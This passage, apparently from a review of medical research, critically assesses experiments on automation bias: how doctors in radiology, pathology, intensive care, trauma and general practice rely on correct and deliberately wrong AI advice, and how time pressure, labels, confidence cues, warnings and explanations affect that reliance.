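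On the subtle cases, the share of emergency medicine specialists who said they would order a scan rose 42.6 points, from 12.5% to 55.1%. The rise was 36.1 points for general practitioners and 26.8 points for emergency medicine residents. Experience in emergencies evidently doesn't stop a second reading of an X-ray from influencing doctors.

However, the 42.6-point change is in what doctors said they would order, and it overstates the AI's effect. Before the AI's output appeared, doctors could ask for a scan only by answering "not sure", so Cırıl and colleagues counted those who were certain of a pneumothorax as not wanting a scan. Some of them may have wanted one all along. Also, the two answers contradicted each other in 30% of all pairs. When the researchers excluded these pairs, the rise across all doctors and X-rays shrank from 18.6 points to 5.1.

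Doctors' responses after missing a subtle pneumothorax are a better guide. They initially missed it in 339 readings of the subtle cases. After seeing the AI's output, they asked for a CT scan in 211 of these (62%), six times the rate at which the dermatologists corrected their mistakes. This may be because a scan lets a doctor act on a warning without having to believe it. In the threshold model, such a doctor tests before treating.

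Every AI output in the Turkish study was correct, so the study could not measure how many of its doctors would have followed a false alarm or been reassured when the AI missed a pneumothorax. Cırıl and colleagues suspect that the risk is greatest for the least experienced. They cite a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI, and the finding by Dratsch and colleagues that inexperienced radiologists were the most susceptible to wrong suggestions.

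A hospital that gives AI to its junior doctors because they improve most in trials with an accurate system may therefore also be giving it to the doctors most likely to follow its mistakes. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how often the system errs and how serious the errors are. In the breast study, early residents who saw a falsely low estimate for a cancer chose the right next step less than half the time.

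### Does the machine label add weight?

Gaube and colleagues also tested the effect of the label by telling doctors that some advice came from an AI and some from an experienced radiologist. All the advice was correct, so higher accuracy means the doctors accepted more of it.

The AI label raised acceptance somewhat. Accuracy was 4.2 points higher with the label among doctors in internal and emergency medicine and 3.2 points higher among radiologists. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, but the effect was clear in a model that combined the groups. In that model, the label doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis when the X-ray had no marks and raised them by only about a fifth when it had marks, though the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

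The label also raised radiologists' confidence in their diagnoses by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale, but it had almost no effect on the other doctors' confidence. Neither group rated the quality of the advice differently according to its supposed source.

In an earlier study, the same team used the same materials with a mix of right and wrong advice, which is a better test of automation bias. Radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than advice labelled as human, but followed both to the same degree. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy about equally under either label. Cırıl and colleagues, by contrast, cite research in which the AI label lowered accuracy when the suggestion was wrong.

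On balance, clinicians seem to give wrong advice little more weight when it is labeled as coming from an AI than when it is labeled as coming from an experienced radiologist. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument about bad information, at least for commission errors. But a mediocre AI's advice could still deserve less weight than an experienced radiologist's.

### Radiologists who underuse accurate advice

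The strongest evidence against a general tendency to overtrust AI comes from economists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of disease on chest X-rays from 324 patients. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate, the patient's clinical history or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.

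The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists had read about its performance and studied 50 examples of its output, and few of them thought it inaccurate. When they could see its estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. They were more accurate when they could see the patient's history, which the AI had never seen.

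To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines all the evidence correctly. They used cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without the AI, in some instances at least two weeks apart so that the radiologist would have time to forget. From the unaided estimates, the AI's estimates and the experts' verdicts, they calculated what the probability should have been given everything the radiologist and the AI knew. They then fitted this equation to the estimates that radiologists made with the AI:

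log odds with AI = b × strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds without AI

The odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Taking logarithms makes it possible to add separate pieces of evidence. The ideal reader has b and d both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as b being larger than d, which means the radiologist gives the AI too much weight relative to their own reading. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight, which the paper calls automation neglect.

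In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88. The flag in the brain scan example was six times as likely on a scan with a bleed as on one without, so it should have raised the doctor's estimate from 20% to 60%. A doctor with these weights would raise it only to 32%.

The best-fitting version also assumes that radiologists ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. This second error can make them revise their estimates too much even while they underweight the AI. Suppose the software mostly picked up a bright spot the doctor had already considered, so its flag should raise the doctor's estimate only from 20% to 27%. A doctor who overlooks the overlap still raises it to 32%.

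Together, the two errors explain why the average benefit was zero. Radiologists became more accurate when they saw that the AI gave a disease a very low probability. When the AI's estimate was between 20 and 60%, they raised their own estimates, although the ideal reader would have lowered them. A radiologist already alarmed by a shadow on the X-ray has reason to worry less if the AI, analyzing the same image, puts the probability of disease at only 40%, even though that figure can look like evidence of disease on its own.

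The averages hide differences between radiologists, about 48% of whom did better with the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Another study they cite found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more, so accurate self-assessment may matter as well as skill.

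### How both results can be true

Dratsch and colleagues studied what happened when the advice was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists weighted advice correctly across all cases. Someone who always moves part of the way towards an AI's answer gains too little when the AI is right and still loses some accuracy when it is wrong, so they show automation neglect on average but also make commission errors. The dermatologists behaved this way, as did the clinicians in the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled.

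The inexperienced radiologists probably did so badly when the AI's suggestions were wrong because they had weak evidence of their own, not just because they gave the suggestions some weight. They had about five months' experience with mammograms and little confidence in their readings, whereas the radiologists in the chest X-ray study diagnosed patients routinely. A reader with weak evidence will end up close to the AI's answer even if they give the AI no more weight than it deserves.

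The AI advice also differed between the studies. Dratsch and colleagues showed mammography readers a single category per case and planted the errors, after first showing them ten correct answers in a row. The chest X-ray AI made its own mistakes and gave probabilities, so radiologists could often see when it was unsure, even if they used that information badly.

These differences suggest that overreliance is most likely when readers are new to a task and the advice looks certain, and underreliance when they are confident in their own judgement. No experiment has varied all these conditions, so it is hard to say how much each one contributes.

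Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. They found that most cases were best handled by either the AI alone or a radiologist alone. Many more would go to a radiologist with the AI's estimate if radiologists correctly combined the AI's evidence with their own.

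## Experiments under time pressure and in simulated wards

Many researchers expect time pressure to worsen automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in the pathology experiment that found a 7% rate of negative consultations.

The 28 participants were nearly all pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round they did ten of the images against a ten-second countdown. The image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone, but they could still enter an answer after that. The AI was a real model that the researchers had trained on breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

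Laboratories need these estimates because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure. The table gives the normalised weight of advice, which ignores the direction of a change. The last row comes from an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024).

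| Measure | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in negative consultations (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight of advice, all images | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Weight of advice, negative consultations | 0.58 | 0.65 |

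### How advice can help on average and still mislead

With the AI, the experts' average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. But they changed 38 correct classifications to wrong ones after wrong advice, and corrected only 29 wrong ones after correct advice.

Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a sample contains 30% tumour cells and a pathologist first estimates 50%. If an AI estimate of 20% leads the pathologist to revise this to 24%, the error shrinks from 20 points to six, but the new estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold. The 38 negative consultations usually had larger errors, averaging about 24 points, but they made up only 7% of the 560 decisions with AI. Even if each had added 15 points of error, an average improvement of 3.7 points in the other 522 decisions would have been enough to produce the overall gain.

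The excess of negative over positive consultations, 38 to 29, is weak evidence of harm. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time.

The experiment also had no group that repeated the task without AI. When people judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, their answers will sometimes fall on different sides of 25% even without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. Because the AI round always came second, practice could explain part of the improvement.

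### Ten seconds per image

The time limit did not make negative consultations more frequent. But with only 19 in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure made automation bias more severe, because both the weight of advice and the average error were higher in the negative consultations made under time pressure. They ran no statistical test on these figures, and either increase could be due to chance. The weight rose by 0.07, less than its standard error of about 0.09, and the error rose by about 1.3 times its standard error.

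The rise in the weight given to the AI across all images, from 0.48 to 0.54, is better established (p = 0.017), but it may have been sensible. When the errors in two estimates are independent, the best weight for each depends on the square of its typical error. The time limit raised the experts' unaided error by 13%, and its square by 27%. If 0.48 was the right weight without the limit, the right weight with it was therefore 0.54. The exact match is partly luck, since the errors were probably not independent, but it means that the extra reliance isn't evidence of extra bias.

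Some of the rise may not reflect reliance on the AI. Suppose an expert ignores the AI but estimates 28% in the first round and 34% in the second because the image is hard to judge. If the AI's estimate was 60%, the expert still scores 6/32, or 0.19. Hurried estimates probably vary more between rounds, which would raise the score.

To show bias, the researchers would need to find that hurried experts were worse at separating good advice from bad. They tested how well the experts did this overall, but did not compare hurried with unhurried answers. The AI's weight in the final answer was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of that gap would appear even if experts couldn't tell good advice from bad, because someone whose first estimate was far off by accident will tend to do better the second time, with or without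 help.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The weight of advice fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, so it was about 0.18 lower for experts with more than 15 years' experience than for those with under five. Similarly, in the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were the best at resisting wrong suggestions. However, only two of the pathology participants had less than five years' experience, and Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced people may also underuse accurate advice.

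Each extra point of confidence in the unaided answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with a weight of advice 0.03 lower, while each extra point of confidence in the answer given with AI was associated with a weight 0.08 higher. Participants rated their confidence after answering, so agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident, rather than confidence leading them to rely on it.

### When the AI repeats an expert's mistake

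A negative consultation requires the expert to start out right. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) used the same 28 experts' answers to study what happens when the expert starts out wrong and the AI agrees. They call the effect confirmation bias, and their study directly tests decision reinforcement.

The researchers looked at cases where the expert's first and final estimates were both more than five points off. In 78 of these, the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's first estimate and erred in the same direction. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer, and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.25. In another 139 cases, the AI's estimate was further away, and the weights were 0.43 for the AI's estimate and 0.47 for the expert's first estimate. Average confidence was 3.87 out of 5 when the AI agreed and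 3.24 when it didn't.

The difference in weights is hard to interpret. When two estimates are close together, a statistical model can't easily separate their effects on the final answer. The researchers also applied stricter conditions to the first group, keeping only cases in which the final answer erred in the same direction as the AI.

The difference in confidence fits decision reinforcement, but the experts may have been surer about those images from the start. The researchers had collected confidence ratings in the first round, so they could have tested this better by measuring the change between rounds. Even a real increase in confidence would not have been irrational in itself, because agreement is some evidence of being right.

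Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but reported that the bias weakened. They measured how much of the gap between an expert's first estimate and the AI's remained in the final answer. The share was 0.65 without the time limit and 0.56 with it. But an expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's estimate leaves 65% of the gap, however close the two estimates were at first. If experts under time pressure always moved 44% of the way, the share would fall to 0.56 with no change in confirmation bias. The result may therefore be the same increase in reliance, measured in another way.

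### Haste and the order of events

Experiments on people outside medicine suggest that studies of haste disagree because people with less time stay closer to whatever came first, whether that was an AI's prediction or their own decision. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two of these experiments. In the first, people saw an AI's prediction at the start of the task, and those with less time stayed closer to it when it was wrong. In the second, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with less time were less likely to switch to it.

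*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) fits this pattern, though its results were mixed overall. Under time pressure, lay participants answered faster and relied too much on the AI when its advice came before their own judgement. Participants without time pressure did not show this difference. The AI's estimate also came early in the pathology experiment, because it was on the screen when the experts looked at the image for the second time.

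If the pattern holds for doctors, haste would lead to more commission errors when software marks a scan before anyone opens it, and more underreliance when a doctor consults a chatbot after forming a view.

Haste can also limit what people see, leaving them with little evidence to weigh against a system's advice. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 adults judged whether two photographs showed the same person, with the photographs disappearing after two, five or ten seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and answered again. The system's help improved accuracy most when the photographs had been visible for only two seconds.

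The participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time, and people typically get only 70 to 80% of such comparisons right, so following it more was reasonable. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy at every speed, but each person saw only two of them per speed, too few to show much about whether rushing made them harder to catch. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because the task was too easy.

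Doctors in a hurry may have similarly good reasons to rely on AI. In *The PERFORM Study*, residents in obstetrics and gynaecology answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Language models scored 76.9% and 67.5%. The models' scores probably fell because the timed questions were harder, and adjusting for this raised the residents' timed score to 56.5%. The residents therefore did nearly as well as the models without a time limit but much worse with one. They had no AI advice, so the study can't show whether they would have used it well.

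### Trauma decisions against the clock

Emergency clinicians have more practice at deciding quickly than most people in these experiments. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 clinicians from surgery, emergency medicine and critical care on 12 cases based on real injured children. In each case, the clinicians listened to a report of about 90 seconds and had to decide within 30 seconds of its end whether the child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. In some cases a screen summarised the findings as they came in. In others it also gave recommendations at the end. The researchers wrote these themselves to control how often the "AI" erred, and made three of the 12 wrong.

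Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). The summary alone made no clear difference. However, the recommendations may not explain the whole gain. When clinicians settled on an answer while the report was still playing, before any recommendation appeared, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in the cases with only a summary.

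Clinicians chose an answer before they heard the examination findings in about half of decisions. In 134 of 408 decisions, they had moved on to the next case before the recommendation appeared.

Clinicians who did see a wrong recommendation rarely followed it. They changed a right answer to a wrong one twice and kept 29 right answers. They were also reluctant to accept good advice. After a correct recommendation, they corrected 15 wrong answers and kept 51 wrong ones. Clinicians made another 12 decisions only after a wrong recommendation had appeared. Six of these were wrong, but the experiment can't show how many would have been wrong without the recommendation.

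One surgical resident reported feeling more exposed than a senior doctor might, and said that in a real emergency, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says."

The experiment shows that experienced clinicians in a hurry can largely ignore an AI, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that haste causes automation bias. Because every case had a time limit, it doesn't show whether they would have used the advice better with more time. Among these studies of clinicians, only the pathology experiment compared advice with and without a time limit. It found heavier reliance under the limit, but not more frequent negative consultations. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for ordinary work pressure, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to the number of specimens waiting.

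### Dangerous doses in a simulated intensive care unit

The trauma clinicians judged recorded cases on a computer. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a more realistic setting, with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six patients with sepsis. For each patient, they chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw an AI's recommended doses, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the AI's recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

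The researchers had invented the recommendations. Each physician received four safe ones, including the first, and two unsafe ones. The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have stopped the unsafe recommendation or asked for a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if already senior) in 92% of cases, so about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations passed without either response. The 29% leaves out requests for help, so it isn't comparable with the 92%.

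Physicians could evidently tell safe recommendations from unsafe ones, but a real system would make unsafe recommendations far less often. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, physicians would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. Not all of those stops would be mistakes, since doctors disagree about the best doses in sepsis, and these physicians' own first choices varied widely.

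Junior physicians, with less than five years in intensive care, asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. The two groups stopped or escalated similar shares of the unsafe recommendations, 94% and 91%. Asking for help may therefore have made up for some of the juniors' inexperience, if a senior colleague would have rejected the unsafe recommendations.

Physicians wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing the AI's recommendation, in 57% after seeing an unsafe one and in 36% after seeing a safe one. A doctor who calls for help after seeing a strange dose is using the AI's mistake as a warning, and a count of accepted and rejected advice would miss this.

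Physicians were sometimes influenced even by recommendations they rejected. After seeing the AI's doses, they changed their own prescriptions in 46% of cases, and the weight of advice, a measure of how far they moved toward the AI's dose, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician who would never give ten times the usual dose may still prescribe more than they otherwise would after seeing it recommended. The physicians who didn't ask for help appeared less influenced.

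Eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38 physicians, recorded 37% more fixations on the AI's screen after unsafe recommendations. The physicians did not look more at the AI's explanations, the monitor or the chart. They may have recognised the doses as wrong without needing to investigate.

In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and let an unsafe recommendation through. That is too few to estimate how often colleagues have this effect, but in a real unit a doctor may have to resist both the software's recommendation and a colleague who trusts it.

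These results probably overstate how well physicians would catch errors in practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a dose only moderately too high would be harder to notice. The physicians had about seven minutes for each patient and were not under time pressure. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on patients in real time, which gave them a reason to be suspicious.

A wrong dose in sepsis can kill, so the experiment is often relevant to arguments about high stakes. But every case was equally serious, and no real patient was at risk. To test the effect of stakes, an experiment would have to present doctors with the same mistake in both high-stakes and low-stakes cases. None of these experiments did that, so they don't show whether high stakes make clinicians check more carefully or follow warnings more readily.

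### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Cases in general practice are less dramatic, but the diagnosis is more uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions to ask. At the end of each consultation, the doctor submitted up to three diagnoses.

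The list contained the right diagnosis in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. The doctor's first choice was right in 47.8% without it and 57.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

The study had an unusually good control for measuring overreliance. The assistant also ran in the other 120 consultations, but the doctors couldn't see its suggestions. When its leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the wrong suggestion was hidden, the doctor made the same mistake in 19 of 47 (40%). Without this control, researchers might have attributed all 29 matching errors to the AI, although doctors would probably have made most of them without seeing its suggestions.

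After adjustment, showing wrong suggestions raised the rate of errors that matched them by 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37). The experiment was too small to establish overreliance, though the estimate suggests it could be substantial.

Correct suggestions had a similar effect. Doctors' first diagnoses matched the correct suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) when it was visible and 47 of 73 (64%) when it was hidden, a difference of 18 points. Doctors who could tell good suggestions from bad would have adopted more of the correct ones, but these unadjusted figures from small groups give little sign that they could.

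Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, supplied the licence and is listed among the authors' affiliations. Three family doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used the assistant, and the researchers published their data and code, which limits the company's influence on the result. Other features of the study may have favoured the product. The doctors could not look anything up or ask a colleague, which they could do in a real surgery. The simulated patient and the assistant both ran on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the patient may have described symptoms in ways that were easy for the assistant to recognise.

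The consultations took place in April and May 2025, and a current assistant would probably be wrong less often. The researchers also chose difficult cases, which raised the error rates of both the doctors and the AI.

The assistant appeared to help in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, but not in the easiest, where it fell by eight. That fits the idea that uncertain doctors gain most from advice, but the method exaggerates the difference. The researchers defined a case as hard if doctors without the assistant had got it wrong, and each case had only about three such attempts. A case that three doctors missed through bad luck would count as hard, and the next doctor would probably do better with or without AI. The same flaw could make the assistant look harmful in easy cases.

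The study also recorded how many consultations each doctor had completed in the previous two hours, which reflects ordinary workload better than a countdown does. The assistant seemed to help less when doctors had been busier, though this could be chance (p = 0.08).

Mastrianni and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence on uncertainty, because a statistical model had identified their borderline cases before the experiment began. In those cases, clinicians' odds of a correct decision were 2.2 times as high with the summary and recommendations as without AI, compared with 1.8 times across all cases. The two estimates overlap too much to show that advice helped more when the case was uncertain. It is harder to say whether wrong advice also does more harm in uncertain cases, because all the wrong recommendations in the study concerned borderline decisions, with no clear-cut ones for comparison.

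## Trials of AI advice on diagnosis and treatment

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial that prompted Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection about bad information. The computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran it in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to write prompts and evaluate answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got GPT-4o's suggestions unaltered, while for the other half the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

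Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and the group whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

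Those averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the second group scored only about 62% on the cases with flawed advice. By the same reasoning, they ranked the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases, so the errors often didn't mislead them. Some may never have seen the flawed advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in the two groups consulted ChatGPT.

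Twenty hours of training was evidently not enough to protect these physicians. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

It also had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show that flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 physicians in Pakistan averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. If the 44 physicians would also have scored 43% without AI, even the group with planted errors did far better with it than they would have otherwise. The two trials may have used different cases and marking, so that comparison is only suggestive. A hospital deciding whether to offer such a tool would need to know how doctors perform without it.

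### A traffic light beside the advice

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias among 72 physicians with AI training. All of them saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of the six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating averaged the confidence of three language models. The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

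According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, a trial registry, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were each to rate their confidence in the recommendation. The light was to be red if their average rating was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests, orange if it was higher but under 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%. GPT-5.1 was also the model that gave the advice.

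Physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The accuracy figure may have done little by itself, because half of the advice in the trial was wrong, while the figure for a model that does well on medical tests would have been much higher than 50%. The light, unlike the figure, varied from case to case.

The second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice, so its gain of 7.6 points does not show that the cues undid about half of the 14.0-point loss in the first trial.

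### When the light is wrong

A rating can fail by reassuring a doctor about bad advice or by raising doubts about good advice. The published result averages all six cases, so it doesn't show how physicians behaved in either situation.

Planted errors were probably easier for the three raters to catch than a model's own errors. If a researcher swaps the diagnosis, the result is a recommendation GPT-5.1 would not have written, so GPT-5.1 is likely to rate it poorly. When GPT-5.1 makes the mistake itself, whatever caused the mistake may also cause it to rate the answer highly. Other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

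Suppose that 5% of a model's advice is wrong, and a warning light turns red for 90% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Then 0.6% of the answers without a red light are wrong. If the light turns red for only half of the wrong answers, that rate rises to 2.8%, nearly five times as high, but the doctor can't tell from the light which rate applies.

A red light would also be a less reliable sign of an error in practice than in the trial. Half of the trial's advice was wrong, and at that rate 90% of red lights would mark a real error. If 5% of the advice were wrong, only 32% of red lights would, even if the light still flagged 90% of errors. Doctors who find that two in three red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them, as they do with drug alerts.

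The closest evidence on misleading signals concerns citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They then saw answers from a system running Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model, with the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

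Whether they changed their minds depended heavily on the citations.

| First answer and advice | What the physician did | At least one citation seemed to support the advice | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right | Adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

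Giving the citations some weight was sensible. On questions that three physicians rated, the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of them found a supporting citation and 65.8% when they didn't. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Chanda and colleagues did not assign the misleading citations at random, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more inclined to read an ambiguous passage as support for the AI. The numbers are also small. To measure the effect of a wrong traffic light, researchers would have to show some physicians a false green and others a true red beside the same bad advice. A false green might do more harm than a misleading citation, because it gives the doctor no passage to check.

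### Warnings about error

A simpler remedy is to warn people that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with an invented disease. In the first, 175 university students imagined they were clinicians and sorted pictures of tissue by whether they showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI made suggestions that were systematically wrong for some of the pictures. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third nothing.

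The first two messages contain the same information, but the one about errors did more to stop people from following wrong suggestions. Judging by this experiment, Qazi and colleagues' remedy, which gave an accuracy figure, used the less effective wording.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also helped. Participants sorted 60 pictures with the AI and then another 25 without it. Those who had seen the warning were less likely to keep repeating the AI's errors. In the third experiment, people with a warning and an AI still made more errors than people with no AI.

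That last result applies to a task people can do well alone, seeing which colour is more common, so a biased adviser has little to offer them. But a doctor facing an unfamiliar disease might still do better with a flawed adviser and a warning about its flaws than with no adviser.

### Explanations

Developers often add explanations so that doctors can see what an AI based its answer on. Jabbour and colleagues tested such explanations in 2023, using an older kind of model that classifies patients from their data and chest X-rays. They gave hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop supplying enough oxygen or clearing enough carbon dioxide. Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises the study as finding that biased predictions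 made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below the clinicians' unaided level with the biased predictions alone and 9.1 points below it with explanations added. The 2.2-point difference between these results could easily be due to chance.

The explanations were heatmaps, which can show which parts of an X-ray influenced a model's diagnosis but not whether the model interpreted them correctly. The diagnosis may therefore be wrong even when the heatmap highlights the lungs. Highlighted bones suggest that the model is responding to something like age, but this helps clinicians only if they know it is a bad sign and stop to think about it.

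Language models can explain a diagnosis in words, and a doctor can check the explanation against the facts of the case. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. A control group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with brief reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

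Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than the control group. The diagnosis alone raised accuracy by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when they saw its reasoning. When they saw a diagnosis without reasoning, they did so 25% or 31% of the time, depending on whether the text around it was accurate. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's errors. The reasoning group received better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. The group also followed correct advice slightly more often. In cases where the versions of the advice were all right or all wrong, the reasoning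 gave no significant advantage.

Radiologists did worst with wrong advice when it came as a list of five diagnoses. When the top diagnosis on the list was wrong, they gave it as their own 63% to 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from considering anything else. But the list's top diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, more than in the other formats, and radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes unaided. The experiment did not record what they thought before they saw the advice.

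### Learning from patients an AI has already sorted

Even if warnings and explanations fail, doctors might learn that an AI is wrong by seeing how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 105 physicians recruited online treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. They knew only that an AI had classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

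The labels were meaningless because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, giving it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the rest. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

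Physicians made the labels look accurate by following them. A typical physician treated about 27 of the 30 highly sensitive patients and 17 of the 30 less sensitive ones. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 of the highly sensitive patients and 14 of the less sensitive ones would recover. The highly sensitive patients did better only because the physician had treated more of them.

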